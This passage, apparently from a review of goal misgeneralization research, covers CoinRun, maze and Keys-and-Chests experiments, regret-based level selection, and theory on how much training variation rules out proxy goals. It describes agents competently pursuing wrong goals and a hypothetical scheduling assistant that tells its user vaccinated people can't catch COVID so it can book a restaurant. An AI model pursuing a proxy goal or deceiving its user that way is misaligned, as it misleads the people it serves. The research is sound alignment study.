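If the designer of CoinRun had mistakenly written a rule that pays 10 points for reaching the right-hand wall instead of the coin, nobody would notice as long as the coin was next to the wall. If the designer then moved the coin to make training more diverse, an agent that stopped at the coin would earn nothing, and one that ran past it to the wall would earn 10 points. More such levels would teach the agent more firmly to ignore coins. The cause would be a wrong reward rather than goal misgeneralization, but the agent would behave much like one whose goal had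 misgeneralized.

The reward is more likely to be wrong in distinguishing levels, where the goal and its proxy differ, because the designer can be misled by the same coincidence as the agent. If the coin has always been by the wall, the designer has had no chance to notice that rewarding the agent for reaching the wall is different from rewarding it for reaching the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that the reward is reliable in distinguishing levels, but they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases.

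A simple calculation shows how much the errors matter. Suppose the reward mistakenly pays for the proxy goal in a fraction e of the distinguishing levels and for the intended goal in the rest. Suppose also that choosing the wrong one of the two always costs the agent the same amount, L. Compared with pursuing the proxy, pursuing the intended goal then gains the agent an average of

(1 − e)L − eL = (1 − 2e)L

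in each distinguishing level. If the reward is wrong in one distinguishing level out of ten, more variation still helps, at 80% of full strength. If it's wrong in half of them, more variation does nothing on average, and beyond that it strengthens the proxy.

This calculation assumes that the errors occur at random. If they cluster in one kind of situation that the agent can recognize, it can learn the proxy there and the intended goal everywhere else. The agent could then learn the wrong behavior in 5% of distinguishing levels even though the reward is right in the other 95%. Training that favors levels where the agent earns less than it could may make this worse, because an agent with the intended goal will appear to fall short wherever the reward is wrong.

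InstructGPT's advice on stealing from a grocery store shows how inconsistent human ratings could keep more varied training from separating the intended goal from its proxy. One of the model's developers told Shah and colleagues that the ratings for informative answers to harmful questions had probably been quite noisy, with some raters preferring the harmful answer and others rejecting it. Even if the model gave the advice because its training included too few harmful requests, adding more with ratings like these would have rewarded harmful answers in some cases and penalized them in others.

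The objection is stronger when the reward is only a stand-in for the outcome the designer wants, because extra variation then exposes the agent to more cases where the two differ. The coin reward depends directly on the desired outcome, so the objection is weaker there. Shah and colleagues recommend making sure the reward is good before trying to prevent goal misgeneralization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future training methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare levels and encourage safe behavior there, instead of assuming the reward is correct.

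## How much separating experience is enough

Distinguishing levels can correct a proxy goal only if training includes enough of them. In CoinRun, randomizing the coin's position in 2% of levels made a large difference, but Langosco and colleagues tried no smaller share above zero, so their result doesn't show whether fewer would be enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues looked for the minimum by proving theorems about when a training objective allows a proxy goal, and by training agents with shares of distinguishing levels from one in ten to one in 100,000.

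### Why a high average score leaves room for a proxy goal

Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for the highest average return over the levels in the training distribution, but in practice it falls slightly short. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that training ends with a policy whose average return is within ε of the maximum. They assume nothing else about which policy it is.

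As before, α is the share of training levels that are C-distinguishing, meaning that an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly can lose more than C on them. Let β be the same share in *deployment*, the situations in which people use the agent after training. All other levels in both distributions are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

**Theorem 1.** If α ≤ ε, at least one policy comes within ε of the best average return in training but, in deployment, pursues the proxy goal perfectly and falls more than βC short of the best average return on the intended goal.

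The proof builds such a policy level by level. In non-distinguishing levels, the policy pursues the proxy perfectly, which by definition makes it perfect for the intended goal too. In each distinguishing level, it pursues the proxy perfectly in a way that loses more than C, which by definition is always possible. In training, it loses at most 1 in a share α of levels and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most α, which is no more than ε. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of levels, so its average loss is more than βC.

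Suppose that 1% of the training mazes have the cheese away from the corner (α = 0.01) and that training gets within 0.02 of the best average return (ε = 0.02). A mouse that ignores the cheese loses at most 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 on average in training, which is within the tolerance. Suppose also that every deployment maze is distinguishing (β = 1) and that the same mouse loses more than 0.8 in each (C = 0.8).

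Theorem 1 shows only that this outcome is possible, not that it is likely. A mouse that always goes for the cheese gets the best possible average return, so it also meets the objective of coming within 0.02 of the best. Which of the two mice training produces depends on which behavior is easier to learn with the given network and algorithm, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave this out of the theorem.

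The theorem also doesn't guarantee safety once α exceeds ε, but a similar calculation gives a partial guarantee. If an agent loses at most ε on average over all training levels, it can lose at most ε/α on average over the distinguishing ones. With ε at 0.02, this cap is 1 when α is 0.02, which is no protection. It falls to 0.2 when α is 0.1 and to 0.04 when α is 0.5. Doubling the share of distinguishing levels halves the cap, with no sharp line between too few and enough. The cap applies in deployment only if the distinguishing levels there are of the same kinds and in the same proportions as in training.

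### An objective based on the largest regret

An agent's *regret* in a level is the gap between the best return possible there and the return the agent gets:

G(π, θ) = max V_R(π′, θ) − V_R(π, θ),

where the maximum runs over all policies π′. If a mouse could earn 0.90 in a maze but earns nothing, its regret is 0.90. The *minimax expected regret* objective, which goes back to work by Leonard Savage in 1951, favors the policy whose largest average regret is as small as possible. It amounts to a game against an *adversary*, an imagined opponent that looks at the policy and then picks the distribution of levels in which that policy has the most regret.

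A mouse that ignores the cheese does badly in this game, however rare misplaced cheese is in the training distribution, because the adversary can pick only mazes with the cheese far from the corner.

**Theorem 2.** If a policy's maximum regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, then its average return on the intended goal in deployment is within ε of the best, for any α, β and C.

The proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole level. A single policy can then behave optimally on every level, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has an average regret of at most ε on every distribution the adversary could pick, including the deployment distribution. In the example above, the agent loses at most 0.02 in deployment, while the mouse that ignores the cheese loses more than 0.8.

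Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse. If a policy comes within ε of the best average return on every possible distribution of levels, its maximum regret must be within ε of the smallest achievable. Any training method that protects against all changes in the distribution must therefore produce a policy with near-minimal maximum regret, even if the method doesn't use regret. The designer must be able to train the agent with a correct reward on whatever levels the adversary picks, but doesn't need to know what the proxy goal is.

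Theorem 2 reaches a strong conclusion partly because it assumes that the agent is within ε of the smallest possible maximum regret. This is much harder to achieve than a near-optimal average return, since an agent within 0.02 of the best average may still fail completely in 2% of levels, while one within 0.02 of the smallest maximum regret can't fail badly in any. The theorem doesn't show that any training method meets this standard. It also assumes that the adversary always finds the largest regret. If the adversary can fall short by up to δ, the bound on the agent's loss grows from ε to ε + δ.

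The guarantee also weakens if the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose some levels hide the cheese in one of two identical boxes, and the mouse may open only one. With these levels, the adversary can keep the mouse's regret at 0.5 or higher, whatever the mouse does. Once the mouse's regret in ordinary mazes is below 0.5, the objective no longer rewards improvement there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' bound for such cases would allow a loss of up to ε + 0.5 in ordinary mazes. They note that refining the objective along lines proposed by Michael Beukman and colleagues can address this.

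In a maze where walls cut off the cheese, regret is zero, because the agent's return and the best possible return are both zero. An adversary that picks the levels with the lowest return would favor such mazes, even though the agent learns nothing from playing them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this kind of adversary, in most settings around 80% of the mazes it kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of those from the generator that puts the cheese in the corner. The resulting agents performed poorly even in ordinary mazes.

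Regret measures how far an outcome falls short of the best one, not how much harm it does. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that results of this form can't distinguish beneficial outcomes from detrimental ones. They propose comparing an agent's performance with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. By that standard, a mouse that ignores the cheese does no harm, because the return would also be zero without a mouse. But if things already stand at 0.99 on a scale from 0 (a catastrophe) to 1 (the best possible), a policy within 0.02 of the best could leave them slightly worse than having no agent.

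### Keys and chests

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three maze games, including the one with the cheese in the corner and the one with the cheese on a dish. In the dish game, reaching the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to a dish without cheese can't correct its mistake.

The third game, Keys and Chests, has a different kind of proxy goal. Matthew Barnett suggested the task in 2019, and Langosco and colleagues built the first version by modifying the Procgen game Heist. The agent picks up any key it touches and uses up one key per chest it opens, but it earns a reward only for opening chests.

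Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Keys were scarce, so the agent could do well by collecting every key it could find and opening chests along the way. They then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although at most half of them could be useful. Occasionally it even tried to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was carrying, and spent the rest of the episode there with chests unopened.

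Unlike the end of a CoinRun level or the corner of a maze, a key is something the agent needs in order to get its reward. The agent seems to have learned to value keys for their own sake. Langosco and colleagues suggest that this goal may be easier to learn because an agent collects keys more often than it opens chests.

The proxy also doesn't match the intended goal perfectly in training, since an agent that values keys too much will sometimes delay opening a chest. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so opening a chest 40 steps late reduces its reward by only about 4%. An agent loses much more if it is still collecting keys when the episode ends after 128 steps.

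### How training can seek out high regret

No one can search all possible mazes for the one with the largest regret, so the practical approach is *unsupervised environment design*, in which a program keeps changing the training levels to suit the agent's current abilities. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes the aim of this approach as training agents that generalize across all possible configurations of an environment. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out that domain randomization is the special case in which every level gets the same score and the program picks at random.

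Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomization with two methods that score levels by regret. In *prioritized level replay*, the program keeps a store of 4,096 levels and switches between two activities:

1. It draws new levels from the ordinary generator, has the agent play them without learning from them, and estimates the agent's regret in each. Levels with high regret replace those with the lowest regret in the store.
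2. It draws levels from the store, trains the agent on them and updates their regret estimates.

When the agent masters a level, its regret there falls, and levels it still plays badly take the level's place.

ACCEL, short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels", adds a third activity. After training on some levels from the store, the program makes a copy of each with 12 small random changes and estimates the agent's regret in the copies. In the main experiments, a change to a cheese maze could add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting position, but it never moved the cheese, so a copy of a maze with misplaced cheese also has misplaced cheese. If the mouse does badly in one such maze, the store can soon hold many variations on it.

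Both methods use the best possible return in a level. One version of each method computes it exactly. In the cheese games, this requires only the length of the shortest path to the cheese. In Keys and Chests, it requires checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests for each maze. The other version uses an estimate that requires no knowledge of the game. It subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return the agent has achieved there.

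The estimate depends on whether the mouse has reached the cheese by luck. Suppose a mouse always runs for the corner but has happened to reach the cheese once in ten attempts at a maze, earning 0.9. Its average return is 0.09 and its estimated regret is 0.81, so the maze stays in the store. If the mouse has never reached the cheese, its best and average returns are both zero, and so is its estimated regret. The maze then gets the same estimate as one where walls cut off the cheese, although its true regret is about 0.9.

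### The measured thresholds

The researchers trained agents for 200 million steps in the cheese games and 400 million in Keys and Chests. They then measured the agents' average return in 256 mazes from the generator for distinguishing levels. The results differed considerably between games and methods:

| Game | Share of distinguishing levels needed with domain randomization | Results of regret-based training |
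|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | All versions worked at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Worked at some shares where domain randomization failed |
| Keys and Chests | About 10% | ACCEL with exact regret worked at every share tested above zero, but ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization |

Agents that failed in the other two games still pursued the proxy competently, as in the corner game. They reached the dish or carried more keys than they could use.

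Even a 1% share gave the agents about 16,000 mazes from the generator that places the cheese at random, and they still learned to go to the corner. Each round of training used 256 mazes for 128 steps each, so 200 million steps covered roughly 1.6 million mazes in total. By comparison, 2% of the CoinRun agents' 100,000 levels is only 2,000, though the agents could play each one many times. The number of different distinguishing levels therefore can't be what determines whether agents learn the intended goal across games.

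ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games, even at the smallest share of distinguishing levels tested, one in 100,000. At that share, the generator produces only about 16 distinguishing mazes during a training run in one of the cheese games. ACCEL can make these a substantial part of the agent's experience because it keeps copying the mazes where the agent does badly. Prioritized level replay with estimated regret was generally the least robust of the regret-based methods.

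Every method learned from the same number of steps, but the regret-based methods had an advantage unrelated to how well they chose levels, because they also played levels just to score them. This roughly tripled the amount of play and doubled the time a run took in the cheese games.

An experiment with longer training suggests that the extra play isn't the explanation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended domain randomization to 1.5 billion steps in the game with the dish, with three agents per setting. When one level in 1,000 was distinguishing, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after the first 200 million steps. This fits Theorem 1, since longer training should reduce ε. The extra training helped less as distinguishing levels became rarer. Even after 1.5 billion steps, the agents were less robust than agents trained with most regret-based methods for 200 million steps.

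More training probably helps only to the extent that it includes levels that penalize the proxy. Brown and Young trained agents on one object, then on a second for another 3 million steps. The agents still valued features of the first object afterward, even when the second object didn't have them. The second stage contained only the new object, so nothing penalized an agent for preferring the old one.

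Regret-based training also depended less on how prominent the proxy was. The extra copies of the dish in the mouse's observations made little difference to the regret-based methods, which found mazes that separated the dish from the cheese about as often as before. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a prominent proxy may change how the agent responds to such mazes without hiding the agent's high regret from the program that selects them.

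### Why 2% was enough in CoinRun

The 2% that worked in CoinRun lies between the thresholds for the maze games, but the two studies used different measures. Langosco and colleagues counted how often agents ran past the coin, and this became even rarer above 2%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues looked for the share at which the average return in distinguishing mazes stopped being low.

Besides the layout of the games, the training settings may explain some of the difference, though nobody has tested this. Both experiments used PPO and similar networks and trained for 200 million steps, but the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network, was 0.0005 in CoinRun and 0.00005 in the mazes. The lower rate could leave a larger ε after the same number of steps, and so require a larger share of distinguishing levels.

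The size of the penalty doesn't explain the thresholds either. An agent that collects too many keys often loses little reward, while one that goes to the corner instead of the cheese can lose all of it, yet domain randomization needed about 10% in both games. A percentage from one game is therefore a poor guide to what another game needs.

### When the estimates pick the wrong levels

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than drawing levels at random. This was the only case in which the program didn't select distinguishing mazes more often than the generator produced them. Those mazes have only three chests, so the agent rarely gets a high score there by luck. Its best score so far is then well below the maximum possible, which makes the estimated regret too low. Lucky high scores are more common in ordinary mazes, which have ten chests.

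The bad estimates hurt ACCEL more than they hurt prioritized level replay. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to ACCEL's greater flexibility, because a program that can copy and alter levels can also fill its store with the wrong ones more effectively. ACCEL was the most robust method when it used exact regret, so the failure comes from the estimates rather than the objective.

Researchers can calculate exact regret only when they can compute the best possible behavior, as in a small maze. For other tasks, the excellent results with exact regret are better evidence of what the approach could achieve than of what it can do now. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a second agent to estimate the best possible return, or using the predictions of a critic.

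Later work has concentrated on this weakness. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) argue that current regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels and that the problem gets worse in larger environments. They propose a level generator that gets more frequent feedback on its choices, and a new estimate based on the agent's *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse an action is than the agent's usual behavior. In their experiments, the new estimate outperformed existing ones, and using it with the new generator consistently outperformed other methods, especially in larger environments.

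*PACE* (2026) makes a related criticism of prioritized level replay and ACCEL. Common versions of these methods score levels using a critic, so errors in the critic's predictions can distort the scores. A CoinRun critic that predicts a reward at the end of every level makes a serious error of this kind. *PACE* proposes scoring levels by how much the agent learns from them, measured by changes in its parameters.

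Other researchers have replaced regret with *learnability*, which favors levels that the agent solves sometimes but not reliably. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses this approach. If the agent solves a level in a fraction p of its attempts, the level's learnability is p(1 − p). This score peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time and is zero when it always succeeds or always fails.

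A maze that separates two goals can therefore score high on regret but low on learnability. If a mouse always runs to the corner and never finds the cheese, regret is at its maximum but learnability is zero. If the mouse finds the cheese in one attempt out of five, learnability is 0.16, and the maze has a good chance of being selected. Such occasional successes might be enough to teach the intended goal, since the agent can learn little from a maze where it never gets a reward. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that researchers had not studied how learnability relates to goal misgeneralization.

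A method that scores better for general training may not be correspondingly better at preventing proxy goals. A maze can have high regret because the route is long and winding or because the mouse pursues the wrong goal. If there are many hard mazes of the first kind, a program that reliably finds high-regret mazes could still spend most of its time training skill rather than correcting the goal.

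Abdel Sadek and colleagues are optimistic about regret-based training as AI systems become more capable. They argue that a more capable system could also be a better adversary, finding or creating the rare situations where another system pursues the wrong goal. But in their Keys and Chests results, the more flexible adversary did more harm because it relied on a biased estimate of regret. This suggests that greater capability would help only if the regret estimates improved with it.

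### When distinguishing levels never occur

If α is zero, prioritized level replay can't help, because it replays only levels that the generator has produced. The main version of ACCEL can't help either, because its edits never turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When the generator produced no levels with misplaced cheese, agents trained by either method misgeneralized.

The researchers then changed which edits ACCEL could make. In one version, 11 of the 12 edits left the cheese where it was, and the last moved it to a random position. This version filled its store with distinguishing mazes even when the generator produced none, and agents trained this way avoided goal misgeneralization. In Keys and Chests, the last edit instead randomly made either keys or chests scarce. ACCEL also filled its store with distinguishing mazes there, whether it used exact or estimated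 regret.

A more restricted version of ACCEL shows why copying matters. Its last edit moved the cheese to a random position only with probability α and otherwise put it back in the corner, so most copies of a distinguishing maze lost the feature that made it useful. Agents trained with this version did worse than those trained with the main version, which could copy a rare maze without moving its cheese.

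The success at α = 0 depended on the researchers' decision to include an edit that moves the cheese. The program used regret to decide which altered mazes to keep, but training could include only the kinds of variation that the generator and the edits could produce.

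## What added variation cannot rule out

The researchers could give ACCEL an edit that moves the cheese because they already knew the corner was the proxy. Designers usually have to guess which features of training a wrong goal might depend on. If they overlook one, α can stay at zero for the proxy goals that depend on it, no matter how much the other features vary.

### Features that never change in training

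Shah and colleagues point out that every training set holds many features fixed. They imagine an AI assistant that learned to organize Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met her friends in restaurants. That experience fits the goal of booking restaurants as well as the goal of arranging meetings the way Alice prefers. During the pandemic, the assistant may know that she would rather have a video call and still try to book a table. In their example dialogue, it tells her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID. Few designers in 2019 would have thought to include a pandemic in the training data. They also list the absence of a major world war and the low price of clean water in developed countries as fixed features.

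Designers miss relevant features in much simpler tasks too. Shah and colleagues cite a skin lesion classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Another program, for detecting pneumonia, was more likely to diagnose it in X-rays from hospitals whose patients were in worse health. We can call "detect rulers" and "detect the hospital" proxy goals, although a classifier pursues a goal only in a loose sense.

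Some changes to a feature that was fixed in training do no harm, which makes it harder to guess which changes will. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples of arithmetic expressions such as x + y − 3, each with exactly two unknown variables. The model had to ask for the unknown values and then give the answer. It generalized correctly to expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?" before answering. The examples play the role of training, and they fit the goal "ask at least one question, then answer". Testing the model only on expressions with one or three unknowns would not have revealed the problem.

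### A partner that was always right

The agent that followed an "anti-expert" around a 3D landscape is a good case for checking what varied in training and what didn't. Shah and colleagues took it from *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* rather than building an agent to fail. In that paper, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) wanted agents to learn by watching others. They named this one MEDAL-ADR, where ADR stands for *automatic domain randomization*.

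In this technique, each parameter of the environment starts with a narrow range of values. A program widens the range when the agent does well at its edge and narrows it when the agent does badly there. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) hypothesizes that if training is diverse enough, an agent with limited capacity can't memorize a solution for every environment, so an agent with memory should learn to adapt while it is in use. The agent that followed the anti-expert had a memory and received its past rewards as an observation, so in principle it could have adapted to a misleading partner.

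Bhoopchand and colleagues varied seven parameters this way: the size of the world, the density of two kinds of obstacles, the height and frequency of bumps in the ground, the speed of the partner bot, and how often the bot appeared and disappeared. The positions of the spheres and the correct order also changed from task to task. But the bot always followed the correct order, and changing the seven parameters could not make it follow a wrong one. So α was zero or nearly zero for the proxy goal "follow the partner".

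Following the bot was also very useful. Five spheres have 24 possible cyclic orders, and only two earn rewards (the correct one and its reverse), so a random guess is right one time in 12. An agent loses a point for every wrong sphere. Agents that Bhoopchand and colleagues trained without a bot learned to avoid the spheres altogether.

The way the program adjusted the difficulty may have strengthened this reliance. It used a measure of how much the agent gained from the bot:

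CT = ½ · (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo)/E

E is the bot's score. The agent's score is A_full when the bot is there throughout, A_half when it leaves halfway, and A_solo when it never appears. CT is near 0 for an agent that ignores the bot, about 0.75 for one that follows the bot but can't remember the route, and about 1 for one that follows and remembers. The program made the tasks more varied when CT rose above 0.85 and less varied when it fell below 0.75.

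In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained an agent in a small, flat world with four spheres and no automatic randomization. It learned to follow the bot, then to remember the route, and finally to work out the order by trial and error, at which point CT fell back toward 0. When they let the world grow as the agent improved, CT stayed above 0.7 and the agent never reached the trial-and-error stage. They wanted this result because they were studying how agents learn from others, but an agent needs trial and error when its partner is wrong. The comparison rests on individual training runs, and it isn't clear whether the agent from the small world would have abandoned a misleading partner. Still, it suggests that added variety can prolong an agent's dependence on a proxy if the variety makes the alternative harder to learn.

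The finished agent could learn a route from a bot whose movements were up to 30% random, although it had never trained with a noisy bot. But when the bot led correctly for 900 steps and then went wrong, the agent kept following, even though it had already seen the correct order. When the bot showed a wrong route and then disappeared, the agent kept repeating that route.

Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with a variety of partners, including noisy ones and ones with different objectives, so that the agent learns when to trust them. This is a hypothesis, and the designer would again have to guess which bad partners to include. For example, if every bad partner made a mistake within the first few spheres, the agent could learn to trust any partner that starts well, and would still follow one that misleads it later.

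### Yellow, or a line?

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line while varying the maze's layout and size, the line's position and the background. But the target was always both yellow and a line. The agent later preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so the obvious interpretation was that it had learned to seek the color.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that shrinking the image to the 64 by 64 pixels the agent receives made line objects invisible about half of the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. The original result may therefore partly reflect what the agent could see. They redrew the objects in pure colors and used small mazes without dead ends, which cut training time from about 40 hours to 40 minutes per agent. This let them train over 1,000 agents and test them in more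 than 10 million episodes.

The first 100 agents differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the levels it trains on. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original study, while several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. Most remained good at navigating the maze. So the same training procedure, with a correct reward, produced agents that competently pursued different goals.

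Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to how the agents receive images. Each image consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A yellow object shows up in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find it from either. A green line on a black background shows up in the green grid but not the red one. An agent that relies on the green grid can therefore find the line, while an agent that relies on the red grid can find only the yellow gem. To a person watching the game, the first agent seems to choose objects by shape and the second by color.

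To check this, the researchers trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds. When these agents chose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the two lines helped predict its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, accounting for 56% of the variation between agents. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned the shape.

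The backgrounds seem to have mattered too. The red line and the green line gave very different results with textured backgrounds, but much more similar results with black ones. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that the textures were unevenly distributed across the three colors. If so, background variation unrelated to the target influenced which goal the agents learned.

Some goals are also rare. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable, so testing a handful of agents would probably have missed it. The researchers acknowledge that their mazes may be too simple for agents to learn meaningful generalizations, and that real images seldom contain such pure colors, so the finding about color grids may not apply to more complex systems. But it shows that agents can use a feature that a designer looking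 at the game would probably never think to vary.

### How many environments would be enough?

In some settings, researchers can prove how much variation is needed to rule out wrong goals. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) considers an observer who watches an agent behave optimally and tries to infer its reward function. Some ambiguity is unavoidable but harmless. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behavior as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in any environment. Ambiguity matters when two reward functions lead to the same behavior in the environment the observer has chosen but could lead to different behavior in another, as with "reach the coin" and "reach the end" when the coin is at the end.

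Let R be the list of rewards for each state. A policy π is optimal for R in a given environment exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

P_π contains the probabilities of moving from each state to every other under the policy, P_a contains the same probabilities if the agent takes action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount factor. The condition holds when no alternative action is better than the policy's choice. Because the condition is linear in R, each environment rules out part of the space of possible reward functions, just as each of Alice's flight choices ruled out some weights. After several environments, only the reward functions that satisfy the condition in all of them remain.

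Amin and Singh prove that if the observer can freely choose how actions lead from one state to another, a small, logarithmic number of environments removes all the ambiguity that matters. If the observer must choose from a fixed set of environments, repeatedly picking the most informative one is close to the best strategy. But no strategy can separate two reward functions under which the same behavior is best in every environment in the set. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a follow-up, considers settings where a person and an agent act together. The person's reward function remains ambiguous in a single environment, so the paper proposes using several tasks to resolve this.

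The theorem applies more directly to testing a trained agent than to training one. A designer who gives an agent pairs of objects to choose from is in the observer's position. During reinforcement learning, the environments determine which goals earn full reward, but the learning algorithm may still produce an agent whose goal earns slightly less. The theorem also assumes that the agent is optimal and that every environment has the same set of states. If those states don't include color, the observer can't find out whether the agent cares about it. Still, the theorem supports the idea that a few well-chosen environments can rule out more goals than many similar ones.

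A second line of research concerns classifiers. Suppose a program learns to diagnose skin lesions from photographs taken at several hospitals, and rulers appear beside malignant lesions more consistently at some hospitals than at others. *Invariant risk minimization*, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to exploit this difference. It looks for features of the photographs for which one and the same classifier is optimal at every hospital:

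minimize the average of R^e(Φ, β) over all environments e, where β must be optimal for Φ in every e.

Φ is the part of the program that extracts features from a photograph, β is the classifier that uses them, and R^e is the average error at hospital e. The best way to classify from rulers differs between hospitals, so the method should discard rulers and keep features of the lesion.

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out how many environments this takes. In their model, some features have the same relationship to the correct label in every environment, while d_e others have one that changes between environments. If the observations are a linear function of the features and the program extracts features linearly, the method finds the best classifier of the intended kind when there are more than d_e environments. With d_e environments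 or fewer, its solution relies on the changeable features, and some classifier that uses only those features has a smaller training error than the intended one.

A small example shows why the number of features matters. Suppose two changeable features average 2 and 1 for malignant lesions at one hospital, and 1 and 2 at another. Benign lesions have the same averages with the signs reversed, and the spread around the averages is always the same. The sum of the two features then averages 3 for malignant lesions at both hospitals, so it appears not to change between hospitals. A third hospital with malignant averages of 1 and 1 would show that it does change, because the sum there averages only 2. Without the third hospital, the program could learn to rely on the sum and usually be wrong at a new hospital where the malignant averages are −2 and −1.

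Rosenfeld and colleagues assume an infinite number of examples from each environment, so more photographs from the same hospitals would not help. In this respect, the 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin at the end are like many photographs from one hospital. Rosenfeld and colleagues also expect real data to have far more changeable features than there are training environments, so most practical cases would have too few environments to meet the threshold.

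They also show that, for nonlinear models such as neural networks, there is a classifier that is almost optimal for a version of the method's objective and almost identical to the intended classifier in training. Yet it relies on the changeable features once the environment differs enough from training, and its accuracy is close to zero if the relationship between those features and the label is reversed. Like Theorem 1 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, this result shows that a bad solution is possible, but not that training will find it.

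The threshold's numerical value doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning, because an agent's actions determine what it encounters and learns from, whereas a classifier's answers don't affect which photograph it sees next. The method also requires each example to be labeled with the environment it comes from, but the agents in the CoinRun and maze experiments trained on a mixture of levels without such labels.

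Complete randomization can also do more than the threshold suggests. In the example with two features, suppose neither feature were related to the diagnosis at the second hospital. Any combination of them that behaved the same way at both hospitals would be useless for diagnosis, so two hospitals would be enough. This may help explain why placing the coin at random in only 2% of levels worked so well. But designers can randomize only the features they think of.

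*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that performs well under a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model, meaning a model of which variables in the environment influence which others. The closer the agent comes to optimal performance, the more accurate the model must be. Such an agent can't rely on correlations alone, because changes to the environment can break them.

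Their proof covers only decisions that affect the agent's reward without changing the rest of the environment. This excludes most reinforcement learning, where each action affects what happens next. The proof also assumes that the agent already performs well on the intended goal, so it doesn't show that diverse training will produce such an agent. Having a causal model also doesn't guarantee that an agent has the right goal. The imagined scheduling assistant knows that Alice prefers a video call, but this knowledge only helps it argue for the restaurant.

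### When the needed variation is missing

If designers can't supply the variation that separates two goals, they can try to make the system detect the ambiguity. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping all the solutions that fit the training data, for example by training an *ensemble* of models, and asking a person what to do when the solutions disagree. An ensemble of maze agents might stop when it came to a yellow gem and a green line, and its designer could then specify which one is the target.

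Shah and colleagues also describe the drawbacks. If the system acts only when every candidate agrees, it may ask for help too often to be useful. If it averages the candidates, its behavior depends heavily on how plausible the designer initially considered each one. Keeping many candidates also takes more computation.

The candidates may also share the same mistake. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents disagreed about the green line, so disagreement in an ensemble of them would probably have revealed the ambiguity. But most of them chose the yellow gem over the red line. A small ensemble could easily have agreed on the gem and never asked for help, even if the designer wanted the line. Training the same network several times with different seeds therefore doesn't guarantee a useful range of goals.

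Interpretability techniques, which examine a network's internal computation, could help where an agent's behavior in training gives no warning. Shah and colleagues propose using them to select models that behave well for the right reasons. Bhoopchand and colleagues found a hint of the problem in one neuron of their agent, whose activity rose whenever the agent entered a sphere. The rise was smaller after a penalty when the agent was alone, but not when the bot was present. This is consistent with an agent that relies on the bot more than on its own rewards, although a single neuron is weak evidence.

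Another approach is to collect new levels without rewards and use them to find where the candidate goals differ. Armstrong and colleagues tried this in CoinRun with their proprietary method, ACE ("algorithm for concept extrapolation"). ACE belongs to a family of methods that train several models to fit the same data in different ways and then choose between them. DivDis, a published example, trains a network to make several predictions at once and penalizes it when those predictions are too similar on unlabeled data.

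The ACE agent first trained on levels with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 new levels with the coin in random places, without receiving rewards. It moved mainly to the right and saved images from the first 50 time steps of each level. ACE compared these images with those from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end of the level and one for reaching the coin.

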